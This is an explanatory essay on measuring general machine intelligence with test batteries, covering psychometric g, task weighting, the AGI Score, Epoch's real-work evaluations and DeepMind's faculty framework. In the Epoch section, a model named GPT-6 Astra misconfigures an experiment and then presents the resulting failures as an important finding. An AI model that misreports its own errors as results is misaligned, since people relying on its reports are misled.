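# Measuring General Machine Intelligence with Test Batteries: Task Domains, Weights and Formal Extensions

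## What a test battery is and what general ability means

A test battery is a set of tests from several domains whose results are reported together, often as one score. Psychologists have given batteries to people for more than a century, and AI researchers now give them to machines. The usual aim is to measure general ability, which is whatever lets a person or a system do well across a wide range of tasks, including tasks outside the battery. A measure's task space is the set of all the tasks it is meant to cover. A battery contains a small sample of that space, so any claim about general ability depends on an inference from the tasks in the battery to those outside it.

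In September 2026 two industry leaders claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI with human-level ability across the board, had been reached, but neither cited a test battery. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, told reporters at the launch of the model GPT-6 Astra that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." TechSpot (2026) noted that this was his second such announcement of the year.

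The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and added, "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." The Society then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. These range from Alan Turing's Imitation Game, which is about human-like conversation, to a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Astra's published scores included 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line). Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the other proposed dimensions.

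It isn't obvious what overall verdict those numbers support. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because the intelligence in question is general. If he is right, the natural alternative is to give many tests and add up the scores.

### Four steps, and a decision at each

To build a test battery, researchers choose tasks, group them into domains, score each task, and combine the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) adapts tests that psychologists use on people and groups them by Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of human mental abilities. It then scores AI systems on these tests and combines the results into an "AGI Score" between 0 and 100%. Each step requires a choice that no amount of test data can settle.

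Definitions of AGI differ in the tasks they cover. OpenAI defines it as autonomous systems that do better than people at most "economically valuable work," which makes paid work the task space. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that this is a value judgement that favours economic productivity over things like care and ethical judgement. Nvidia's earlier definition required top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, so its task space consists of exams. A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the other. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, had already counted the choice of tasks, and the question of how broad and important each one is, among the most central problems in building an intelligence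 test.

Grouping tests involves judgement because the analyst picks the number of groups, even when using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which tests' scores rise and fall together. When an earlier researcher analysed the Hawaii Battery, a set of short tests for people, he found four groups. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, found five. Their list of tests differed slightly from his, which accounts for some of the difference, but they also explain that they looked for a number that fitted the data closely and was easy to interpret.

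The grouping can decide who wins. Here are two imaginary systems with scores out of 100:

| | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Reading | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

A averages 70 over the five tests and B averages 68. If we group the first three tests into one domain, mathematics, and average over the resulting three domains, the same test results put B ahead by 73 to 57.

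Testers must decide what help a system may have. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, depending on which software setup connects it to the games. Testers must also establish which system produced a result. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society noted that the proof was still open to independent scrutiny and that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model had produced it and Astra had then formalised and verified it. Most of this impressive evidence is therefore about OpenAI's capabilities rather than Astra's.

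When a battery's scores are averaged, a very high score in one domain can make up for a very low one in another. Marcus and Brundage's rule, which requires a system to pass eight of ten tasks, prevents this but doesn't account for how far each result is above or below the passing mark. A system that barely passes eight tasks and fails badly at two meets the standard, while one that excels at seven and narrowly fails three does not.

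### What a total might mean

Suppose a student knows 80 of the 100 words on a vocabulary test. One might make at least three claims based on that score.

Suppose a student scores 80 on a test of 100 vocabulary words. The most modest claim, about average skill on the tested tasks, is that she knows 80% of these words. A bolder claim is about expected skill on untested tasks. If the examiner drew the words at random from a dictionary of 50,000, she probably knows about 40,000 of them, give or take 4,000. The boldest claim is that she has an underlying capacity, such as a good verbal memory, which explains why she knows both the tested and untested words and might also help her with a foreign language. If a classmate saw the list the night before and also scored 80, the claim about average skill is just as true of him, but the other two may be badly wrong.

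In symbols, let *s*(π, *t*) be the score of a system π on task *t*, and let *w*(*t*) be the weight of that task, with all the weights in the task space *T* adding up to 1. Then

- average skill on *n* tested tasks is (1/*n*) Σ *s*(π, *tᵢ*), summing over the tested tasks;
- expected skill is Σ *w*(*t*) *s*(π, *t*), summing over every task in *T*.

Average skill on the tested tasks is an unbiased estimate of expected skill if the tester draws tasks at random, each with probability *w*(*t*). This is easy for a vocabulary test, because the tester can draw words from a dictionary. For general ability, there is no complete list of tasks to draw from and no agreement on the weights.

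Underlying capacity doesn't appear in either formula. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes an ability as an abstract construct that rests on theory and statistics, whereas a score on a specific test can be measured directly. So the capacity is always a hypothesis about why the scores came out as they did. Rebecca Johnson's complaint about the Astra announcements was that people had moved far too quickly from performance on particular tests to talk of an AGI era. In the terms used here, they had evidence of average skill and drew conclusions about the other two.

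A total score also combines how well a system performs with how many tasks it performs well. A score of 70 could come from a system that scores 70 on every task, or from one that scores 100 on seven of ten equally weighted tasks and zero on the other three. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser treats performance and breadth as separate dimensions, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate.

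### Why short batteries work on people

Test batteries are trusted because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are quite different. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it the positive manifold. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) recounts that John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found the pattern in all of them. However, *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, points out that correlations among individual test items are often low, zero or even negative.

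The g factor is a single statistical factor that summarises the positive manifold. For example, *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports correlations of between 0.30 and 0.41 among the cognitive tests in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis gives each test a loading, which is its correlation with the common factor. The loadings for four tests were 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79 (ignoring the minus sign on a timed test, where a lower figure is better). The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor accounts for. The four squares average 0.40, so g accounts for 40% of the variation among people on these tests, which is roughly what Carroll found.

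Forty per cent leaves a lot unexplained, but it is enough to give a short battery a long reach. Suppose that every test in some large pool correlates with every other at *r* = 0.35. The total of *n* tests then correlates with any further test from the pool at

*nr* / √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*).

The score on one test correlates with the score on a new test at 0.35. The total score on four tests correlates with it at 0.49, and the total on ten at 0.54. Adding more tests cannot raise the correlation above 0.59. Four tests therefore provide most of the available information about hundreds of tests that nobody took.

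The choice of tests also seems to matter little. Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three batteries, with 42 tests in total, whose designers had different ideas about what intelligence consists of. They extracted a separate g factor from each battery and found that the three correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The model estimates these factors free of measurement error, so people's raw totals would agree less closely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with five batteries and again got consistent results. According to Deary and colleagues, test scores are also related to performance outside mental tests: scores at about age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national exam results at 16, and moderately with later job performance.

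The evidence for what causes the positive manifold is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that would produce it. The regularity is about as well established as anything in psychology, but the capacity is one of several hypotheses that could explain it. A rival hypothesis, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson in 1916, is that scores correlate because any two tests share some basic mental processes. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this hypothesis as not easily dismissed. If there were a hundred such processes, all independent and equally important, and each test drew on a random forty, two tests would have about sixteen in common. Their scores would correlate at about 16/40, or 0.40, which would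 produce a positive manifold without any general capacity.

Even if Thomson were right, the total would still predict performance on new tests, as long as they drew on the same hundred processes. Human batteries therefore give good support to claims about expected skill, but rather little to claims about an underlying capacity. That support comes from studying people and rests on the assumption, which Chollet makes explicit, that they haven't practised for the test. Claims about machines need separate evidence, and researchers have begun running the same factor analyses on the scores of AI models.

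### Describing tasks without reference to people

Tests for people also rely on assumptions about humans. To compare any two systems on the same scale, theorists describe tasks much more abstractly, as an interaction between an agent and an environment.

Here is a small game. A lamp shows red or green at random, and the player presses a left or a right button. Pressing left on red or right on green earns one point; the other presses earn nothing. The game lasts ten rounds. The player is the agent and the game is the environment. The colour of the lamp is an observation, the press is an action and the point is a reward. In the version that Legg and Hutter give, an agent is simply a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward in the same way. The value of agent π in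 environment μ is the total reward it can expect:

*V*(π, μ) = **E**[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …].

An agent that presses at random can expect 5 points. A second agent, wired to press left on red and right on green, gets 10. A third is programmed only with the information that one of the two possible pairings of colours and buttons is right. It guesses in the first round, checks whether it scored, and makes no mistakes after that, so it can expect 9.5. If the rule of the game is reversed, the wired agent gets 0, while the other two can expect the same scores as before. A battery containing only the original game would rank the wired agent first, but over both games it averages 5, the same as pressing at random.

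With two games it is easy to count each one equally. With infinitely many that is impossible, and some environments have to weigh more than others. One proposal is to favour the simpler ones, which calls for a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on anybody's taste. Take these two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001101110100001011110010100

Suppose both strings continue to a million digits, the upper one in the same pattern and the lower one by coin tosses. A very short program, "write 01 half a million times", prints the upper string. Almost certainly, no program that prints the lower string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the regular string has a tiny complexity and the random one has a complexity of about a million bits.

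There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. The exact length of the shortest program depends somewhat on the programming language, or reference machine.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a short description, which contradicts its high complexity.

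The measure applies to environments as well as strings. A few lines of code can run the lamp game, but a version with a million colours, each with its own randomly chosen button, would need a program about a million digits long.

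## How a system can pass many tests without general ability

In February 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged Watson, the IBM program that had recently won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to take an IQ test. Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*, offered to put together a new battery with its editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research. The challenge was open to the whole field of AI. It had two levels, and programmers could see the types of test in advance only at the easier one. He wrote that only a computer that passed the harder level "could be said to be truly intelligent," and he doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

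In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied to Detterman that a small program had already beaten the human average on some IQ tests in 2003. They agreed with him that IQ tests judge a machine better than a single feat such as winning at chess or *Jeopardy!*. But they didn't think the 2003 program was intelligent, so they took its success as evidence that tests made for people don't work on machines.

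### What the 2003 program could do

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines, written as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most IQ tests use the same few types of question, and they listed nine. The program could answer questions of two broad types, and on the rest it got only the credit for a random guess.

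One type of question asks for the next number or letter in a series. The program checks the series against patterns that are common in IQ tests, such as adding 3 each time (7, 10, 13, 16, then 19) or doubling (3, 6, 12, 24, then 48). A harder example is 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, where each number is the sum of the previous two plus 2, so the next is 32. A person who hasn't met this pattern has to discover it, but the program's code already includes it, as a cross between an arithmetic progression and a Fibonacci sequence.

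The other type asks for letters that complete two or more words. One question gives "wi..nt" and asks which two letters end the first word and begin the second. The program can answer without any information about what the words mean, using only a list of 25,143 words. It goes through those that start with "wi", takes the ending of each, and checks whether adding "nt" to that ending makes another word on the list. The letters "re" work because they give "wire" and "rent".

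The program averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, against a human average of about 100, and scored above 100 on eight of them. Its scores varied widely, from 95 to 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck to 59 and 60 on two tests from the web. Sanghi and Dowe explain that it did well on tests that focus on mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that need general knowledge or an understanding of language.

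Someone also had to reformat most of the questions for the program, changing "wi..nt" to "2-wi-nt", for example, and a small change in wording could make the program fail. When it couldn't process a question with *n* options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/*n* of a mark, the average score from guessing. The program's scores are somewhat generous, since people have to read the questions for themselves. But Sanghi and Dowe had not yet coded most of the question types, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that the program could pass tests it had never seen. That comes close to the harder level of Detterman's challenge, although the programmer did know which types of question to expect.

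Other programs have solved the same sort of question with general methods. *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) mentions researchers who tried number series using methods from theorem proving and from inductive programming, in which a computer works out a program from examples. Such a system would get the same mark as the Perl program for continuing 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 with 127, but its method would have worked outside the domain it came from, while the Perl program would have found a pattern that a student typed in.

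### How people and machines acquire skills

People who do well on number-series questions have learned arithmetic, perhaps seen a few similar puzzles, and worked out the rest on the spot. Nearly everyone acquires the skill in roughly this way, with a similar brain and limited practice. A high score is therefore evidence about the abilities a person used to achieve it, and those abilities also help with other tasks.

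In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that a strong human chess player must have used general abilities to learn the game, because people have no other way to learn it. A chess program can play just as well without those abilities. He concludes that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

Machines also vary far more than people do. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that a machine could show any behaviour a computer can produce, and that a programmer could make one get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. With people, a tester can usually assume that someone who solves a hard problem could have solved an easier one of the same type.

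Statistics from human test-takers can therefore mislead when the test-taker is a machine. In people, completing a series has a very high loading on the g factor, so it ought to be one of the best signs of general ability, yet a tiny Perl program could do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, but most software could not do it in 2012. Testers also cannot work out new loadings for machines as a whole, because there is no standard population of machines to test. Besold and colleagues add the example of reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people but is a meaningless measure for computers.

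A low score can also be misleading, because an intelligent system that didn't share human habits or language might fail an IQ test for reasons largely unrelated to intelligence. IQ tests usually come with instructions in a human language, and in many of them the test-taker must continue a sequence in the "natural" way and is never told whether an answer was right. Besold and colleagues note that researchers who test animals use rewards instead of instructions.

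One could object that the machines people build are less varied than the machines they could build. Today's leading language models come from a few companies that use similar methods and training text, so a pattern that holds among these models might reliably hold for the next one. Testing this requires scores from the models themselves.

### Buying skill

Chollet argues more broadly that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a known task, through either built-in knowledge or training data. Sanghi and Dowe used built-in knowledge when they gave their program a word list and a set of patterns. Chollet's example of using training data is OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that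 reliably beat it. The system was very skilled in the situations its training covered but had rather little ability to adapt to others.

A natural response is to add more tests. Besold and colleagues describe psychometric AI, a research programme that counts a system as intelligent if and only if it does well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of artistic creativity and mechanical skill. A system with only a word list and some number patterns would do poorly on those.

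A developer who knows what the tests are can prepare for each of them. For example, a system could consist of twenty separate programs, one for each test in a battery, and a switch that selects the right program. It might get an excellent total and be useless at a twenty-first test. If the organisers then announce a twenty-first test, the developer can write another program, so the total can still reflect the developer's effort instead of the system's ability, however long the battery gets.

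Probability makes this more precise. When a system passes a test, the odds that it has general ability go up by a factor of

P(pass | general ability) / P(pass | no general ability).

Suppose that a system with general ability passes each test with probability 0.9, and that the twenty-program system does too because its developer prepared it for the tests. Each pass then multiplies the odds of general ability by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even twenty passes are no evidence either way. Now suppose that the tests are secret and the unprepared programs pass only 30% of them. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and three independent passes multiply them by 27, which in this example is stronger evidence than any number of passes on tests the developer expected.

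A good result on a very wide battery might still be indirect evidence of generality. Writing a separate program for each of a thousand tests would take a lot of work, and at some point it would be easier to build a single system that can learn. The strength of this evidence depends on how much work each extra test adds for the developer, and training data can make that amount very small. One large collection of text may contain material for tests in hundreds of subjects, including subjects the developer never thought about.

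People also prepare for tests. Besold and colleagues cite research in which practice on Raven's matrices, a well-known test of visual patterns, improved people's scores significantly but only to a limited extent. They see no reason to expect a similar limit for machines.

Keeping the tests secret helps, but it may not be enough. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that in their preliminary experiments, some simple algorithms scored better than people on a diverse set of randomly generated tasks that the algorithms had not seen before. A system without much general ability can therefore do well on an unfamiliar test, so the choice of tasks matters as well as their secrecy.

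### Replacing the tests that machines pass

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that Detterman's board could surely have found a battery that the average person passes and the Perl program fails. But someone would then improve the program, and the board would have to look for harder tests again every few years. They compare this to the development of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA is more or less any problem that people solve easily and current software can't, so websites need a new one when software catches up.

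If a machine passes six of the ten tests in a battery, and the organisers replace those six with tests it fails, its score drops from six to zero although the machine hasn't changed. The average person might pass all ten tests in both batteries. The new battery is very good at telling people from machines, but that doesn't make it a better test of intelligence. CAPTCHAs that use distorted letters also tell people from machines, but nobody would use them to choose university students. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo add that CAPTCHAs have become so elaborate that some brilliant people struggle with them.

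Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI models on tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026, they did something similar on a small scale, removing a basic chart-making task because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing it makes sense for finding out which jobs still need a person, but it also means the average score covers only the work that models haven't mastered. If Epoch kept removing tasks for this reason, the average could stay flat for years while models took over more and more of the work.

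Researchers have good reason to replace a test once every system gets full marks, because its scores no longer distinguish the systems. If they searched hard for tasks that people find easy and machines fail, and found none, that would be an impressive result. But the evidence would come from the failure to find such tasks, and the score on whatever battery was in use at the time would add little to it.

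### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the extent to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A reasoning test that people or machines can pass from memory has low construct validity, however careful the marking.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of AI tests deal with this problem. Twenty-nine expert reviewers assessed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found weaknesses in what the benchmarks were supposed to measure, which tasks they used and how they scored them. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so in most cases a reader couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. The paper's eight recommendations include defining what the benchmark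 measures, preparing for test questions to turn up in training data, and arguing explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

These counts show that benchmark makers often leave out the information a reader would need to judge whether a benchmark works, but not that most benchmarks fail. A benchmark may measure reasoning quite well even if its makers never defined the word. Averaging many such benchmarks can cancel out random errors, but it won't remove a weakness they share, such as questions that models have already seen.

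### Whether a battery can still predict useful work

A company choosing a model may care only whether the one that does best on the tests will also do best at the job, not whether any model has general ability. A battery could predict job performance well even if developers raised the score entirely by training for specific skills, as long as the job needs those skills.

There is some evidence for this more modest use. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of digital work and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, consists of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects. According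 to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, with better supporting software. But Brand and Burnham warn that the tasks in these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

Epoch's tests of models on its own work come closer to a whole job. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each tried 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable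 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar index scores, 166 and 169, and roughly tied for first place on Epoch's work, at 65%, so the index was a good guide for these two models.

In November, Epoch tested newer models, and this time the index poorly predicted how the top models would rank. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models in the title lead the index with roughly equal scores. On Epoch's own tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model had improved on the benchmarks but not on Epoch's tasks, while Anthropic's had improved on both.

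Even with a gap like Epoch's, a battery's index could predict useful work well enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Suppose that index scores and work scores had a correlation of 0.9 across all models, which would be excellent, and that work scores had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 20 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the work scores of two models with identical index scores would still differ by 17 points or more about one time in six. The October results are also consistent with an index that separates strong models from weak ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks, and the best of them trailed the best closed models by 160 to 171 on the cybersecurity version of the index. The index is much less useful for choosing between the two models at the top.

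Such a percentage is also easy to misread. Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% means the model's output met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, and that Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The unmet criteria may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A researcher who made that mistake would have to redo the experiment, however good the rest of the report was.

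Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. Epoch's models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task is clear, than at designing an informative experiment or a readable chart. Tasks that call for judgement are harder to grade automatically, so a battery of existing benchmarks will tend to contain too few of them.

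A different model can come first on other kinds of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, despite finding it bad at software engineering. The benchmark's 11 domains include chip design, law and quantitative trading. It leaves out government and real estate to concentrate on the areas where the most advanced models will matter most. Epoch's tasks are the everyday work of one small research group. A law firm and a research group that each want the model that does best on real work could therefore be right to choose different ones.

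## Dividing the task space by human mental abilities

Psychologists have been classifying human mental abilities for more than a century, but Krakauer observes that the AI debate about general intelligence has mostly gone on without reference to their work. Two recent proposals for measuring AI do use it. *A Definition of AGI* takes its domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, and a framework from Google DeepMind draws more widely on psychology and neuroscience. Both divide the mind into ten parts, but the parts differ, so a system could do well on one list and badly on the other.

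### How human test scores produced the theory

CHC theory has three levels, with general ability, or g, at the top. Below it are broad abilities, such as visual processing and fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). Each broad ability covers several narrow ones. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists three under fluid reasoning: induction, step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning about quantities.

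Factor analysis can produce levels like these from test scores alone. Suppose a thousand people take nine tests: three with words, three with shapes and three of memory. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64 and tests of different kinds at 0.32. A single factor with the same loading on every test can't explain this, because it would make all the correlations equal. So the analyst tries three factors, one for each kind of test. If each test has a loading of 0.8 on its own factor, two tests of the same kind should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which they do. If the three factors also correlate with each other at 0.5, tests of different kinds should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32, which matches the scores too.

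The analyst then repeats the analysis on the three factors. One higher factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each is enough to explain their correlations of about 0.5, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The three factors correspond to broad abilities and the higher one to g.

John Carroll used factor analysis on a far larger scale, reanalyzing more than 400 studies. His 1993 theory had eight broad abilities and over 70 narrow ones, according to *Giftedness*, a review of theories about gifted people. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had a similar list of broad abilities but rejected the idea of a single general factor above them. Kevin McGrew combined the two theories in 1997. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, traces the merger to years of consultation between Carroll, Horn and the makers of the Woodcock–Johnson, a widely used test battery. McGrew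 also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

The theory is therefore a compromise between people who disagreed about its top level, and psychologists are still revising its middle level. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* describes a version with 17 broad abilities, three of them unconfirmed, and reports that leading experts think the evidence may support as many as 20. A list of exactly ten domains has to merge some of these abilities and drop others.

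### From the theory to an AGI Score

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces one of McGrew's lists, which has 16 broad abilities. In their ten domains, Hendrycks and colleagues combine general and specialist knowledge into one domain and three kinds of speed into another. They put the storage and retrieval of long-term memories in separate domains, while McGrew's list treats them as one ability. They leave out smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement and motor skill, saying that they want to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

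Each domain is worth 10% of the AGI Score, so one point here means one percentage point. The narrow abilities share out the ten points. On-the-spot reasoning, which is close to CHC's fluid reasoning, has five of them:

- **Deduction (2 points).** A system can earn these by getting 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions.
- **Induction (4 points).** The system takes two private sets of Raven's matrices, the visual pattern test, once as pictures and once described in words. In each form it earns one point for reaching the 50th percentile of people and two for reaching the 90th.
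- **Theory of mind (2 points).** The system has to work out what other people know or believe, and must reach human accuracy on two benchmarks.
- **Planning (1 point).** It must get at least 90% on two planning benchmarks.
- **Adaptation (1 point).** It must make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the test-taker has to infer a hidden sorting rule, which then changes without warning.

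For long-term memory storage, a system can earn four points for linking separate pieces of information, three for remembering the gist and three for exact recall. In one test the system reads a new 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another it sees 10 to 20 words and must name them later with at least 90% precision and recall. The tester starts a new session and switches off external tools so that the system can't reread the conversation.

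A tester needs some judgement to decide whether a system has passed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their battery as a list of tasks that anyone can check by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Reaching the target score on some benchmarks is necessary to earn the points. On others it is sufficient, as long as the system hasn't memorised the answers and its success holds up under further checks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two careful testers could arrive at different totals.

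Many of the points are all or nothing. A system gets four points for hallucinating on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts, without using search. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) puts GPT-5's rate at more than 30%. A successor would gain nothing by cutting this to 6%, but would gain all four points by cutting it to 4%. Visual perception has a similar gap. A system gets two points for mastering one of five tasks and four for mastering all five, so mastering a second, third or fourth task adds nothing. The score could therefore stay flat during rapid progress and then jump.

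A score of 100% is meant to show that a system matches a well-educated adult, but the pass marks don't describe any one adult. For speed, the system only has to match the average educated person. Full marks on induction require reaching the 90th percentile, so only about one in ten people in the comparison population could get 100%. Another point of the score requires generating a realistic short video, which nobody can do without equipment. The paper acknowledges that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree.

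These are the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, with a typical task from each domain:

| Domain (10 points each) | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
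| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
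| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both results are now old, so the table is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November, still used figures from the original paper. In October 2025 Adam Khoja, one of the battery's authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later reposted the essay written with Hiscott and said that newer models had increased this confidence.

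Khoja and Hiscott described GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. That is correct as a count of points, but the 43 missing points aren't equally hard to gain. They include ten for memory storage, seven for speed, and six each for working memory, retrieval and vision. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. A system could therefore score 90% without having solved memory storage.

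The zero for memory storage is the most useful number in the table, because a battery made only of exams in mathematics, law and science could miss this weakness. A system can answer every question on those exams without remembering anything from the day before. A battery based on a list of human abilities is less likely to miss something that nearly every adult can do.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

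Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026. They argue that existing efforts, including *A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The second criticism has some merit. *A Definition of AGI* uses human results to set its pass marks for theory of mind and speech recognition, but many of its other pass marks are round numbers such as 80% or 90%.

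DeepMind's list has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response.

Two more abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Factor analysis is only a small part of the background, since Burnell and colleagues also draw on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind.

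To assess a system, researchers would first give it a wide range of held-out tasks, kept private so that developers can't prepare for them. An independent party would check the tasks and the results. Next, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, for each of the ten faculties, the researchers would calculate the percentage of these people the system outperformed. They would report the percentiles as a profile, with no total score.

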